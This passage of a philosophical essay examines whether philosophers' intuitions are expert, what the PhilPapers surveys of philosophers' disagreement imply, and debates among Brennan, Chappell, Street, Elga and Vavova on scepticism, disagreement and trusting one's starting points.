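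Gonnerman, Buckner and Weinberg, in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, apply this to philosophy. They ask whether training might give philosophers better concepts, better theories or more practical skill with imaginary cases, and find no good reason to think that any of these makes their intuitions more reliable. Steve Clarke, who developed the argument, compares philosophers with nurses. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack can ask her colleagues, but she will also see what happens to the patient. A philosopher who thinks it permissible to divert the trolley can only ask her colleagues, who may agree because they share her starting point.

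Andow (2018), in *Why Don't Philosophers Do Their Intuition Practice?*, adds that if training improved intuitions, practice should improve them further. But philosophers don't practise giving verdicts on imaginary cases the way musicians practise scales, and it isn't clear how they would tell whether the practice was working.

#### Who has to prove what?

In *Replies to Ichikawa, Martin and Weinberg* (2009), Timothy Williamson answers Weinberg's demand for evidence that philosophers have real expertise. Williamson agrees that experiments could in principle discredit any profession's methods, but he denies that a profession has to stop using its methods until experiments have vindicated them. Under that rule, the experimenters would also have to stop, because nobody would have vindicated their ways of interpreting results. The claim that physicists have expertise is an empirical hypothesis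 too, and nobody expects them to wait for psychologists to confirm it before they do physics.

This reply was strong when nearly all the experiments had used students. It is weaker now for moral cases like the trolley problem, because researchers have since tested philosophers directly and mostly failed to find the advantage. Tobia and colleagues say it is up to defenders to produce their own evidence. In areas of philosophy where hardly anyone has run such tests, Williamson's presumption is about as strong as before.

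Neither side has found a neutral way to decide who must produce evidence first. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong considers whether philosophers could borrow rules from the law, and finds that rules based on a claim's form, on how strongly people believe it, or on the consequences of error do not help.

#### Bach's reply

Bach accepts that feedback matters but thinks philosophers receive more of it than their critics suppose. He defends philosophers' theories, not their intuitions. A theorist can see whether her theory is simple and whether it unifies things that had seemed unrelated. If these virtues indicate that a theory is successful, she can learn from experience which kinds of theory work, even from the armchair.

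This is a plausible account of how philosophers learn to build better theories. A student who proposes a clumsy or contradictory theory usually gets criticism within a week. It would also help explain why philosophers are good at evaluating arguments but not much better than other people at judging cases, since they get prompt criticism of how they evaluate arguments and little reliable correction of how they judge cases.

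Bach's feedback can lead philosophers to the truth only to the extent that its indicators are reliable. A weather forecaster can check whether her signs of rain have preceded rain, but a philosopher who wanted to check whether simple moral theories have tended to be true would need some other way to identify the true ones. Someone with bad starting points could respond to all of this feedback and still end up with an elegant but false theory, such as one on which pain on Tuesdays doesn't matter.

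### Stable answers and true answers

People who change their verdict only because the cases came in a different order fail to treat like cases alike. Experiments on order effects therefore test procedural rationality, and on the cases tested, philosophers do about as badly as everyone else. This is compatible with Chappell's claim that philosophical argument removes incoherence, because that claim concerns the effect of arguments once someone has noticed a conflict. But the results count against assuming that trained people will notice conflicts in their own judgments without help.

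The experiments don't show whether a stable answer is true. Caligula would approve of both the push and the diversion, whatever their order or wording, so judging expertise by stability would make him more expert than most professors of ethics.

Instability does imply a minimum rate of error, however. Suppose the order in which we read about the two trolley acts makes no difference to whether they deserve the same rating. A philosopher who changes her mind with the order must then be wrong in one of the two orders. If 19 per cent of philosophers would change their minds, then philosophers as a group must be wrong at least 9.5 per cent of the time, averaged over both orders. In the disease problem, 47 per cent would change their choice with the wording, so if the same programme is the right choice under both wordings, they must be wrong at least 23.5 per cent of the time. A group whose answers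 never changed could be right every time or wrong every time.

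## What surveys of philosophers' disagreement show

Philosophers who give incompatible answers to the same question can't all be right. Surveys of their opinions therefore put an upper limit on how many have reached the truth, but can't show which ones have.

### The surveys of 2009 and 2020

In *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) describe a survey they ran in 2009 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. They invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, mostly in the United States and Britain, and 931 (47 per cent) completed it. Each of the 30 questions had two to four answers. Respondents could accept or lean towards an answer, or say something else, such as that they were undecided or that the question was unclear.

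They repeated the survey in 2020 with 100 questions. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. To measure change since 2009, they looked separately at 100 departments chosen in much the same way as in that year's survey. In these departments, 648 of 2,407 philosophers took part.

The table compares these departments with the 2009 results on five questions. Libertarians about free will think people act freely, and that they couldn't if earlier events determined everything. Physicalists think everything is physical or depends entirely on what is physical. Platonists think abstract objects such as numbers exist, and nominalists deny it. In ethics, consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best results, deontologists think some duties hold even when breaking them would do more good, and virtue ethicists start from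 what good character is.

| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| God | Atheism | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| | Theism | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| | Other | 12.6% | 13.3% |
| Free will | Compatibilism | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| | Libertarianism | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| | No free will | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| | Other | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| Mind | Physicalism | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| | Non-physicalism | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| | Other | 16.4% | 16.8% |
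| Abstract objects | Platonism | 39.3% | 37.2% |
| | Nominalism | 37.7% | 36.7% |
| | Other | 23.0% | 26.1% |
| Ethics | Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| | Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| | Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| | Other | 32.3% | 38.0% |

Philosophers' overall views changed very little in eleven years. Across the repeated questions, the largest shift relative to rival views was 7.5 percentage points, away from the view that the standards for knowing something are the same in every context. Among people who answered both surveys, most shifts were under two points. These are net shifts, so ten philosophers who become theists cancel out ten who stop being theists. Still, the small shifts fit the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views.

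The respondents weren't a random sample. Both surveys leaned heavily towards the analytic tradition that dominates English-speaking departments, and in 2020 women and historians of philosophy were less likely than others to reply. Correcting for gender and specialism changed few of the 2020 results by more than three points, but this couldn't account for differences the researchers didn't know about.

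In 2009, specialists' answers differed from other philosophers' by about nine percentage points on average, leaving out the "other" responses. The largest gap in 2020 was in the philosophy of religion, where 78 per cent of the specialists who took a side were theists, compared with 17 per cent of the non-specialists who did. Perhaps studying the arguments leads people to believe in God, or perhaps believers choose to study them. The surveys can't settle which. But if God exists, about five in six of the non-specialists who took a side are wrong, and if not, nearly four in five of the specialists who did are wrong.

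### At most 40 per cent can be right

Suppose experts split 40, 30 and 30 per cent among three incompatible answers. At most one of the answers can be true, so at least 60 per cent of the experts are wrong.

The real split in ethics is close to this. Of the philosophers surveyed in 2009 who chose exactly one of the three theories, 38 per cent were deontologists, 35 per cent consequentialists and 27 per cent virtue ethicists. If the theories exclude one another, at least 62 per cent of these philosophers were wrong. Some philosophers doubt that the theories exclude one another, and about 15 per cent of the whole 2020 sample endorsed a combination of them.

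Disagreement in a survey sets an upper limit on the share of philosophers who are right, but the actual share may be much lower. On the existence of God, 83 per cent of those who took a side in 2009 were atheists, so at most 83 per cent were right, and only 17 per cent were if God exists.

The maximum proportion of philosophers who could be right is lower for all five questions together than for a single question. Anyone who is right about all five must be right about ethics, so among philosophers who chose a single answer to each question, the proportion who are right about all five can't be higher than the proportion who are right about ethics.

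### Should an agnostic take up philosophy?

Brennan (2010), in *Scepticism about Philosophy*, considers what this disagreement means for someone who has no opinion about what consciousness, justice or knowledge is, and who wants to find true answers as much as to avoid false ones. Brennan argues that such a person has no good reason to take up philosophy, at least not for the sake of the truth.

He imagines ten theories of consciousness, one of which is true, each accepted by a tenth of the profession. The philosophers are all equally able, careful and well informed, and everyone who studies the subject ends up accepting one of the ten. The agnostic has no reason to expect to do better than they did, so if she joins them, she will probably accept a false theory.

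Suppose the agnostic values a true belief at 1, a false belief at −1, and no belief at 0. If studying consciousness gives her one chance in ten of being right, its expected value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so she does better not to study it. This result depends on her caring equally about truth and error. If a false belief were less than a ninth as bad as a true one was good, studying would be worthwhile at the same odds. Brennan allows that philosophers may be twice as likely as other people to be right, but that won't persuade this agnostic unless it brings her chance above one half.

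#### Outsiders and insiders

Brennan calls his conclusion outsider scepticism because it applies only to people without philosophical views, who he thinks should stay out of philosophy. His argument doesn't depend on insider scepticism, the stronger claim that philosophers lack good reasons for their views and should give them up. He is willing to suppose that equally capable people can disagree and all be justified. An agnostic who wants true beliefs would still have no reason to take up philosophy, since justified beliefs can still be false.

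The two kinds of scepticism are hard to keep apart, however. Suppose the agnostic ignores Brennan's advice, reads for five years and comes to accept the fourth theory for reasons that seem excellent to her. She is now an insider, and on Brennan's view she may be entitled to her belief. Yet she could have predicted at the start that she would find the reasons for *some* theory excellent, and that the theory would probably be false. To keep her belief, she has to say that her reasons now count for more than her prediction, and her colleagues will say the same of their reasons for the other nine theories.

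#### Does the argument refute itself?

The claim that philosophy is unreliable seems to be a philosophical one, so if philosophical arguments can't be trusted, neither can Brennan's. Brennan answers that philosophy might be reliable on the few matters his argument needs, such as probability and what makes two people equally well placed to judge, and unreliable on nearly everything else. He adds that it would be embarrassing if this objection were philosophy's best defence. Seipel, in *Philosophy, Famine Relief, and the Sceptical Challenge from Disagreement*, grants that a critic could call this exemption ad hoc, but thinks the complaint does little to defend philosophy. That seems right, because showing that the sceptic contradicts himself doesn't give the agnostic any reason to expect philosophy to reach the truth.

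Another defence is that philosophers at least find out which theories are false. This would raise the agnostic's chances of choosing the true theory only slowly. If all ten theories seem equally likely to her, philosophers have to refute eight before she has an even chance. Brennan also points out that refuted theories tend to return in improved versions.

#### Where the one in ten comes from

Brennan admits that real people don't pick theories at random. He expects that Christians who take up philosophy are more likely than atheists to end up as moral realists, and that students trained at Harvard are more likely to follow Kant than those trained in Canberra. So he stipulates that his agnostic has no such leanings, and treats the outcome as random because it will look random to her.

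On Chappell's account of philosophical argument, a person with no leanings would have nothing to reason from. A more realistic agnostic has no theory of consciousness but does have many other beliefs, and standards for judging arguments, and these will largely determine which theory she ends up with. The figure of one in ten only measures ignorance of where she starts, as it does for the stranger who reasons her way to one of ten moral outlooks. But that ignorance is what matters in deciding whether to enrol, so Brennan's advice still holds.

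Seipel objects that Brennan expects too much of any method. Peter Singer argued from the duty to rescue a drowning child to a duty to give famine victims much more than most people do. Many of his critics reject the principle that connects the two cases. Seipel thinks no method can settle such a dispute unless the two sides already share enough values, and that before sceptics blame the methods, they have to show, case by case, that philosophers do share enough. This is a fair defence of the methods, but if philosophers don't share enough values, the agnostic has just as much reason to doubt that she will reach the truth.

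### Chappell's replies

Chappell responded to Brennan in 2012 by asking what the alternative to philosophy is. An agnostic might refuse to make any judgment, which he finds an odd attitude toward so many questions at once. If she instead divides her confidence evenly among the rival theories, he argues, reflection should help her, because removing inconsistencies and learning more about the issues can only improve her position by her own standards. He thinks it probably helps from an outsider's perspective too, since philosophers have surely solved a few problems and we have no reason to think that reflection makes people's beliefs worse on the rest. He concludes that philosophy is extremely fallible but still better than nothing.

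This reply works if the agnostic can study philosophy without being converted to a theory. Suppose she gives each of ten theories a probability of 10 per cent and then finds a contradiction in two of them. She can now give each of the others 12.5 per cent. She has learned something and still believes none of them, so she hasn't run the risk she feared. Brennan objects that eliminating theories gives her no reason to believe anything, but she may be content with that. She is still in danger if she does what philosophers usually do and goes on to believe one of the remaining theories.

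Chappell also questions whether finding true answers matters as much as Brennan assumes. He accepts that it is one important aim, and that philosophy's record on the central questions is somewhat disappointing. But he values understanding more, and he thinks philosophy is very good at showing how views depend on one another. Someone unsure whether only results matter can still know that *if* only results matter, a surgeon should sometimes kill one patient to save five. Philosophers who disagree about what the surgeon should do can agree about this conditional. Chappell recognises that he may simply be rejecting the values that Brennan gave his agnostic.

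Chappell's last doubt is about whose reliability we should measure. If only one of the ten watches in a drawer keeps time, someone who takes one at random will probably be late. But the person wearing the good watch is reliable about the time, however bad the other nine are. Chappell suggests that "philosophy" may be like the drawer. Reasoning carefully from good starting points is a different method from reasoning carefully from bad ones, and people who use the first may be highly reliable even though philosophers in general are not.

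He admits that this doesn't help the agnostic choose a school, because there is no neutral test for which one is right. It helps an insider only if her starting points are good. Brennan's figures don't rule that out, since he never denied that some philosopher may have got everything right.

### Blunders and different starting points

In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends each work out in their heads what they owe for a shared restaurant meal. One gets $43 and the other $45. Suppose each gets such sums right 95 per cent of the time, and that they get different answers when both are wrong. Out of 10,000 meals, only the first friend is right on 475, only the second on 475, and both are wrong on 25. So when they disagree, the chance that the first friend is right falls from 95 to 49 per cent. She should stop being confident and do the sum again.

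Chappell thinks disagreement is a warning in a case like this because it indicates that somebody has made a mistake. Disagreement that comes from different starting points doesn't indicate that. Anyone who starts where Caligula did and reasons well will approve of torture, whether or not torture is wrong. His approval therefore shouldn't make anyone more or less confident that torture is wrong, just as a fossil shouldn't make the woman who thinks the world is five minutes old any less confident of that. We already knew that a coherent person could approve of torture, and Chappell thinks that finding someone who does adds nothing to that possibility.

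Several philosophers disagree with Brennan. He cites Adam Elga, who holds that we should give the view of an equally qualified person as much weight as our own, and Richard Feldman, who argues that a given body of evidence generally justifies at most one attitude. Thomas Kelly, by contrast, holds that we needn't always revise a view when an equally qualified person disagrees, because we may reasonably think that they have misjudged the evidence. Gideon Rosen thinks that the evidence can permit more than one conclusion, and 70 per cent of the philosophers who answered that question in a 2020 survey agreed with him. Since their colleagues disagree about this too, philosophers who give equal weight to colleagues' views have to ask how confident they should be in doing so.

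Someone on Elga's side can reply to Chappell that real disagreement, unlike a merely possible rival, is evidence of how reliably people acquire good starting points. Suppose a question has ten possible starting points, one of which is right. A woman thinks that upbringing gives 90 per cent of people the right one and scatters the rest evenly among the other nine. If she knows nothing else about herself, she should be 90 per cent confident that she started in the right place. If she then meets a careful thinker who started somewhere else, and judges them both by the same figures, her confidence should fall to about 48 per cent.

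Now suppose she thinks that upbringing scatters people evenly over all ten places. Her confidence should then be 10 per cent both before and after the meeting. Chappell is right that meeting the rival adds nothing in this case, but only because she had already allowed for how widely people's starting points vary, which left her with little confidence to lose. If she thinks the two accounts of upbringing are equally likely, the meeting reduces her confidence from 50 to 17 per cent.

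Chappell wouldn't accept that she must treat herself as a random draw. She knows what her starting points are, and if one of them is that torture is wrong, she can use it to conclude that Caligula started badly. This reasoning begs the question unless she may rely on the judgment that he disputes. So the dispute about disagreement depends on whether people may trust starting points they can't prove.

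#### Telling the two kinds apart

The friends at the restaurant can use a calculator to find out who made the mistake. In philosophy, the nearest equivalent is to show someone the conflict in their beliefs and see whether they change their mind, as the promise-keeper did. But a person may refuse because their starting points support the refusal, because they are stubborn, or because they haven't understood.

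David Lewis and Richard Cartwright disagreed about how often philosophers reach what they called an ultimate impasse, in which both sides have considered every argument and still disagree. As Stoljar reconstructs the exchange, Cartwright thought that an apparent impasse only means that philosophers have more work to do. He doubted that the two sides still had a difference of opinion if nothing that could influence the intellect would settle the matter. Lewis thought such impasses were real and fairly common, and gave as an example his own dispute with Graham Priest, who believes that some contradictions are true. He also thought that a person at such an impasse could keep her belief. Cartwright's standard is very hard to apply, because nobody can tell whether both sides have considered every argument.

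The surveys provide some indirect evidence. If disagreements came from a few large differences in starting points, a philosopher's answer to one question should help predict their other answers. To some extent it does. In 2020, theists were much more likely than atheists to be libertarians about free will and to think abortion impermissible. But Bourget and Chalmers found that, together, the ten answers that best predicted the rest explained only about 12 per cent of the variation. The remainder could come from many small differences in starting points, from blunders, or from the crude wording of the questions.

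Philosophers can differ in their standards as well as their beliefs. Nicholas Rescher argued that they accept different theories partly because they weigh virtues such as plausibility, generality and elegance differently, and that argument can't fully settle how much each should count. A philosopher who cares most about plausibility may reject an elegant theory that her colleague accepts, without either making a mistake by their own standards. Similarly, the simulated reasoners reached different equilibria under different weights.

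Most real disagreements probably come partly from blunders and partly from different starting points. Philosophers' verdicts on the trolley cases change with the order of the cases, so at least some of their differences there are due to something like blunders. Someone who can't tell which kind of disagreement she is in has reason to lose some confidence, though less than she would in a disagreement over a restaurant bill. People also have an obvious motive to decide that their opponents blundered and they did not.

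### If the aim isn't truth

Disagreement would matter less if philosophers weren't trying to discover which theory is true. When asked in the 2020 survey for the most important aim of philosophy, respondents could choose more than one answer. Understanding was the most popular, at 56 per cent, followed by truth or knowledge, at 42 per cent.

Beebee (2018), in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, argues that philosophers do not and cannot know many of the substantive claims they make, partly because they disagree so much. She proposes equilibrism, the view that philosophers should aim only to find the positions, or equilibria, that can withstand examination. In *What is the point of philosophy?* (Beebee 2026), she describes the result as a menu of well-developed theories, each viable on its own terms, and has no hope of finding out which is true. She says that even if a few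 lucky philosophers know the answer to some question, the experts as a group don't.

Beebee thinks the menu is worth having because it gives people a special kind of understanding. She has defended compatibilism about free will but says she doesn't know whether it is true. She does know the main theories, their strengths and weaknesses, and which intuitions and methods lead people to each, so she understands free will much better than a first-year student does. This understanding doesn't require truth, since most of the theories she grasps are false. In *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine* (Beebee 2025), she adds that philosophers' main job as researchers is to produce good public work, and that their personal beliefs aren't important to it.

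Seipel argues that replacing truth with understanding as philosophy's goal doesn't answer Brennan's argument. If philosophers disagree about how to understand a subject, most of them must have failed to understand it, and the agnostic will probably fail too. This is a good objection to the view that understanding free will means seeing why the true theory is true. It doesn't apply to Beebee's view, because a compatibilist and a libertarian can both know the full range of positions. Brennan's agnostic could study with Beebee and be fairly sure of learning that range, but she would still lack the true answers she came for.

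In Mintz-Woo's version of reflective equilibrium, philosophers work out what each moral theory implies, and members of the public weigh the results against their own values. Someone deciding whether to eat meat might learn what follows if only pleasure and pain matter, and what follows if animals have rights. They can then decide which combination of theory and consequences they find easiest to accept. A philosopher may argue for a single view if she expects others to present the alternatives, but she should explain several if she is the only philosopher a patient or committee will hear.

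This division of labour suits people who are good at drawing inferences but no better than others at picking true premises. It also means that the man chooses among the theories based on his starting points, including any errors in them. Philosophers can tell Caligula accurately what he must accept to hold his view, but he may not mind accepting it.

Stoljar objects that we can't separate philosophy from the subjects in which nearly everyone aims at truth. Physicalism is a philosophical thesis, but it is also a very general claim about what the world contains, and Stoljar thinks the evidence for it is the same kind as the evidence for evolution or continental drift. If people may believe that continents move, he sees no reason why they should merely "accept" physicalism as one option among several. He also considers illusionism, the view that nobody ever really feels pain in the way they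 seem to. A woman with toothache can reason that she is in pain, and that illusionism is therefore false. Under equilibrism, she may believe that she is in pain but not that illusionism is false, because that conclusion is philosophical.

This is a serious problem for the claim that philosophers *shouldn't* aim at truth, but less of a problem for the observation that they have mostly produced a menu of theories.

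### Progress or failure?

In the 2020 survey, 42 per cent of philosophers said there had been a lot of progress in philosophy, 47 per cent said a little and 4 per cent said none. Stoljar is optimistic, although he thinks progress is slow and concerns smaller questions than people hoped. He argues that philosophers return to the same topics but ask different questions about them. For example, Descartes held that matter is essentially just what takes up space, and his readers asked how a mind could move such a thing. Physicists no longer think of matter this way, so hardly anyone still asks the question in that form. Philosophers still argue about mind and body, so the debate can look unchanged to outsiders.

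In *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge* (2023), János Tőzsér argues that philosophers set out to establish substantive truths by compelling arguments, and that their permanent disagreement indicates they have failed. He also argues that they aren't entitled to their philosophical beliefs, and he finds no comfortable way to live with this failure.

The two are partly applying different standards. If success requires arguments that compel every competent colleague, philosophers have failed on the questions in the surveys. But requiring such arguments comes close to demanding a neutral standard, which knowledge may not require. Stoljar's standard is easier to meet, because philosophers can answer one question while still disagreeing about the next.

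The surveys also make philosophy look less successful than it may be, because Bourget and Chalmers chose questions that philosophers still widely discuss. A survey of settled questions would find much more agreement. Optimists have to be careful about what they count as settled, though. Brennan recalls that in 1925 Wilbur Urban, a president of the American Philosophical Association, counted it among the discipline's recent achievements that nobody was moving back towards Kant. But Kant came third in 2020 when philosophers named the dead thinkers they most identified with.

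Stoljar complains that Beebee gives no historical evidence that disagreements last longer in philosophy than in other fields. The PhilPapers surveys can't yet provide it, because they span only eleven years, which is too short to distinguish a permanent disagreement from one that is slowly being resolved.

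## Whether one may trust starting points one cannot prove

A philosopher who knows how her colleagues answered the surveys still has to decide what she believes about free will or torture. She could adopt default trust, a policy for which Chappell cites the philosopher Peter Railton, and keep her considered judgments until she finds a positive reason to think them mistaken. Sharon Street argues that anyone who believes in moral truths independent of us already has such a reason.

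### Street's lottery

Street's argument concerns the causes of our values. Srinivasan (2013), in *The Fragile Estate*, quotes an example from Gilbert Harman that suggests why moral truth may not be one of them. You see some children set fire to a cat with petrol, and you immediately judge that this is wrong. To explain your judgment, we have to assume that there are children, petrol and a cat, but not that what the children are doing really is wrong. Your moral sensibility is enough to explain your reaction, and evolution and upbringing seem enough to explain that sensibility.

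The argument then runs like this:

1. Many value systems are coherent, and they conflict.
2. If realism is true, at most one of them is correct.
3. Natural causes gave us our values, and moral truth played no part in the process.
4. So it would be a striking coincidence if those causes had led us to the correct system.
5. So a realist should conclude that she is probably wrong about what matters.

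In Street's view, a realist who stands by her values anyway is like someone who insists, without evidence, that she has won the New York Lottery. Street thinks such a realist is probably among the unlucky people who are "hopeless at recognizing" the moral truth, along with Caligula and a man whose great aim is to count blades of grass. Street gives up realism rather than conclude that we know nothing about ethics. She does so because, on her constructivism, our reasons grow out of our own values, so it's no coincidence if we are often right about those reasons.

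Some realists think moral truth helped shape our moral beliefs. Ethical naturalists identify goodness with something that has effects, such as whatever promotes human welfare. Srinivasan cites Nicholas Sturgeon, who thinks we believe Hitler was depraved partly because he was depraved. Parfit and Chappell can't use this reply, since they hold that moral truths cause nothing.

### Who fixed the odds?

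In a real lottery, a machine gives every ticket the same chance, so someone who thinks her own ticket is especially likely to win either misunderstands the machine or ignores those chances. Chappell replies to Street that the moral truth was not picked by any such process. He thinks it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad in itself than that it is good, and he sees nothing in her argument that obliges him to treat the two as equally likely.

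It isn't even clear what equal odds would be. Suppose we ask on which days of the week pain matters. There are 128 possible answers, from "every day" to "never". If all are equally likely, the probability that pain matters every day is less than 1 per cent, and the Tuesday man's view is as probable as ours. If the equally likely answers are instead "every day", "some days" and "never", the probability is 33 per cent. Srinivasan mentions Andreas Mogensen, who argues that a principle of indifference could supply the low odds Street needs, but that we should reject this use of it.

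The table shows how much a person's final probability that pain is bad depends on her starting probability. The first column gives the probability before she counts anyone's belief in the claim as evidence, and the other columns give it after she counts people's belief.

| Before counting anyone's belief | If people are nine times as likely to believe it when it is true | If evolution would make them believe it either way |
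|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Learning about evolution can move someone from the middle column to the last. This matters a great deal to someone who was unsure whether pain is bad and relied on nearly everybody thinking so, but hardly at all to someone who found it obvious in itself. Street's conclusion that we are probably wrong requires us to start at about 1 per cent, and facts about evolution give us no reason to start there.

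However, Chappell's reply deals with only half of the lottery comparison. Even if chance didn't pick the winning number, it may have determined which tickets we got. Suppose the winning number has always been seven, and each of us gets a ticket at random. Someone who can't see the winning number should still expect to have lost. Chappell has to say that we can tell which starting points are correct, at least dimly, because when we think about pain we can tell that it is bad. Street could answer that this ability, if it is one, came from the same process that gave us our starting points.

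Chappell asks how we would assess an alien species. If we knew nothing about the aliens, we would have no reason to expect them to be good judges of morality. If we found that they were sympathetic and cared for their young, we would think they were on the right track, whatever had made them that way. We might also learn to predict which species would be sympathetic, since sympathy seems more likely to evolve in social animals that gain a lot from cooperation. Humans do fairly well by the same test.

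Street objects that this just reasserts that our values are correct. She allows realists to beg the question to some extent, but she wants an explanation that draws on the general nature of the subject matter. For example, we can explain why our eyes are reliable by pointing out that physical objects are the sort of thing that can affect them. Chappell sees no reason to accept her demand. He says people seeking reflective equilibrium may use all their beliefs, including their beliefs about what is good. That is consistent, but it means we judge the aliens by how closely their values resemble our own.

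### Parfit and the hypnotist

Parfit, also a realist, was more concerned about what causes our beliefs. According to Chappell, he conceded that if evolution had produced most of our normative beliefs, this would count strongly against the view that we can respond to their credibility. He then argued at length that evolution had not produced them.

Chappell found this puzzling. If evolution didn't cause our beliefs, something else in nature did, and on Parfit's own view moral truths had no more influence on that cause than on evolution. If Parfit replied that evolution is especially likely to mislead people, perhaps because it rewards selfishness, he would be relying on his opinion that selfishness is bad. We share that opinion, so whatever produced our beliefs evidently didn't mislead us about selfishness.

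Parfit responded in the third volume of *On What Matters* that we didn't yet know enough about the other possible causes to assume that all of them were unrelated to the truth. He also imagined a hypnotist who tosses a coin to decide whether to make you believe that incest between siblings is wrong. If you found out that you had got your belief this way, Parfit said, you couldn't justifiably assume that it was true.

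Chappell agreed that you couldn't just assume the belief was true, but thought this had been so before you heard about the hypnotist. Either way, you have to check whether you have good grounds for the belief, given everything else you think. He also asked which natural causes could pass Parfit's test. Parfit complained that evolution would have given us the same beliefs whether or not they were true, but if moral truths cause nothing, that is true of every other natural process too.

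Chappell seems right about the test, but the hypnotist is a harder case for him than he acknowledges. Suppose you examine the belief carefully and find no further grounds for or against it, but it still seems true to you. Most of us are in roughly this position with the belief that pain is bad. Default trust would apparently let you keep the belief, but many people would think the coin should make you less sure.

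### When a coin toss decides what someone believes

In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) imagines twins, Jill and Jack, whose parents confess that they tossed a coin to decide which treatment each twin would get as an infant. Jill got one that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive, and Jack got one with the opposite effect. Jill now believes in God, and Elga asks whether the confession should make her less confident.

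Elga thinks the answer depends on how the treatment worked, though Schechter notes in a reply to him that one might think it is clearly yes, because a belief that depends on an irrelevant factor doesn't reflect only the evidence. Elga compares the treatment to the lack of oxygen that pilots may suffer at high altitude, which can ruin their reasoning while making them feel relaxed and confident. A pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and then notices how high she is flying, should distrust her result even if she made no mistake. Jill is in the same position if the treatment makes her overlook what she herself would count as flaws in arguments. But if it gave her different standards of evidence, and she applies them perfectly, Elga thinks the coin gives her no additional reason for doubt.

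One might object that at least one twin has bad standards, so Jill had at most an even chance of getting good ones. She has no independent reason to think she was the lucky one, so she shouldn't be confident that she was. Elga finds this worrying, but he points out that a much older argument ends with the same step: some coherent states of mind are unjustified, we have no independent reason to think that ours isn't one of them, and so we shouldn't be confident that it isn't. Anyone who can block that step in the old argument can block it in Jill's case too. Elga doesn't say how to do this, and claims only that the coin reminds us of a general sceptical problem without making it worse.

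His position sounds less plausible in another example. Suppose you learn that someone tossed a coin last night and would have put your brain in a vat if it had landed tails, while giving you all the experiences you would have had anyway. You can't simply conclude that you were lucky and it landed heads. Elga agrees, but says this case is different because we can step back from how things look and correct for it, as drivers do with a mirror that makes other cars seem further away. We can't step back from all our judgments at once. If it were never reasonable to stand by a judgment that depended on a coin toss, Jill could never reasonably accept what her parents told her, even after they showed her a video of the toss. Whatever she concluded about God after seeing it, the treatment would have shaped that conclusion too. This argument shows that people may stand by *some* such judgments, but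 not that Jill may be as confident as before, since her considered judgment might be that she isn't sure.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes a cause of a belief from a ground for it. His memory that Tom's baby is named Owen both explains and supports his belief that the baby is a boy. "Because I went to Oxford" may explain a philosophical belief without supporting it, but it doesn't follow that one should doubt the belief. According to Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, White thinks that discovering an accidental influence on a belief gives reason to doubt it only when the discovery comes with something else that does, such as disagreement. If he is right, Jill should worry about her disagreement with Jack, not about the coin.

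Vavova thinks accidental influences can be a problem in their own right. In her earlier thesis, *Rational Humility and Other Epistemic Killjoys* (2010), she describes a man who reads some data for an experiment and becomes convinced that the polar ice caps are melting fast. He then learns by letter that half of the participants saw hidden cues that pushed them towards a particular conclusion, but not which half he was in. He can't reasonably argue that, since the ice caps are melting fast and he believes they are, he must have been in the half that saw no cues. The scientist who ran the experiment can keep her own belief about the ice, because she knows, independently of the data about the ice, that she never saw the cues.

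At first Vavova draws a strict rule from such cases. If a person's belief depends on her background, she must lower her confidence unless she has an independent reason to think this background was better than the alternative. Vavova applies the rule to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard on something like a whim. There he came to accept the distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone and sentences whose truth also depends on the facts. He later realized that he would probably have rejected it at Harvard, where W. V. Quine argued against it. Vavova says he should have become less confident in the distinction, since he thought the two universities equally good.

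She argues against calling it luck by imagining that Cohen goes on to take a dozen doctorates. He chooses each university on a whim, and each time finds that another one would have taught him the opposite of something he now believes. If he decides every time that he was lucky to choose the right university, he will have to conclude that he has been extremely lucky. If each choice had an even chance of being right, the chance of getting all twelve right was 1 in 4,096.

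The rule leads to scepticism when it is applied to all of a person's beliefs at once, because nobody could have a reason independent of everything she believed. Vavova therefore limits it to cases in which an independent reason is possible. The man in the experiment could have had one, for example if the letter had told him which group he was in. In her 2016 paper she emphasizes evidence of error. Discovering that someone hypnotized you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine is a good reason to think you may be mistaken, but merely lacking independent proof that you are right isn't.

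Vavova's distinction only partly helps a realist answer Street's argument. If a realist sets aside only her belief about pain, she can use her other moral beliefs to judge whether evolution was likely to get pain right. If she has to set aside all her moral beliefs, she can no longer tell whether sympathy is a good or bad influence, so she has no evidence that her moral beliefs are mistaken or that they are correct. Vavova acknowledges that her theory gives no answer when someone calls all our beliefs into question, and calling all our moral beliefs into question at once comes close to doing that for ethics.

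### Two kinds of luck

Chappell holds that some psychologies fit the reasons there are. If pain is bad, a person with a fitting psychology takes its badness as a starting point for her moral thinking. She also trusts induction, unlike the counter-inductivist. In Chappell's view, her conclusions are justified and can be knowledge when they are true.

Having a true moral belief isn't enough for moral knowledge. Chappell imagines someone who automatically repeats that slavery is wrong but has no idea why. This person is a poor candidate for moral knowledge. Someone with a fitting psychology would recognize the same considerations in cases that looked different, and would notice when a small difference between two similar cases mattered.

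Chappell's account resembles reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief formed by a reliable method. But reliabilists have trouble explaining why a brain in a vat that is an exact duplicate of you seems no less reasonable than you are, even though its beliefs are mostly false. Chappell therefore asks how reliable a way of thinking would be across all the ways the world might have been, giving more weight to the more likely ones. This requires objective probabilities, which he admits are controversial. Someone who doubts that there are objective facts about reasons is unlikely to accept objective facts about which worlds were likely.

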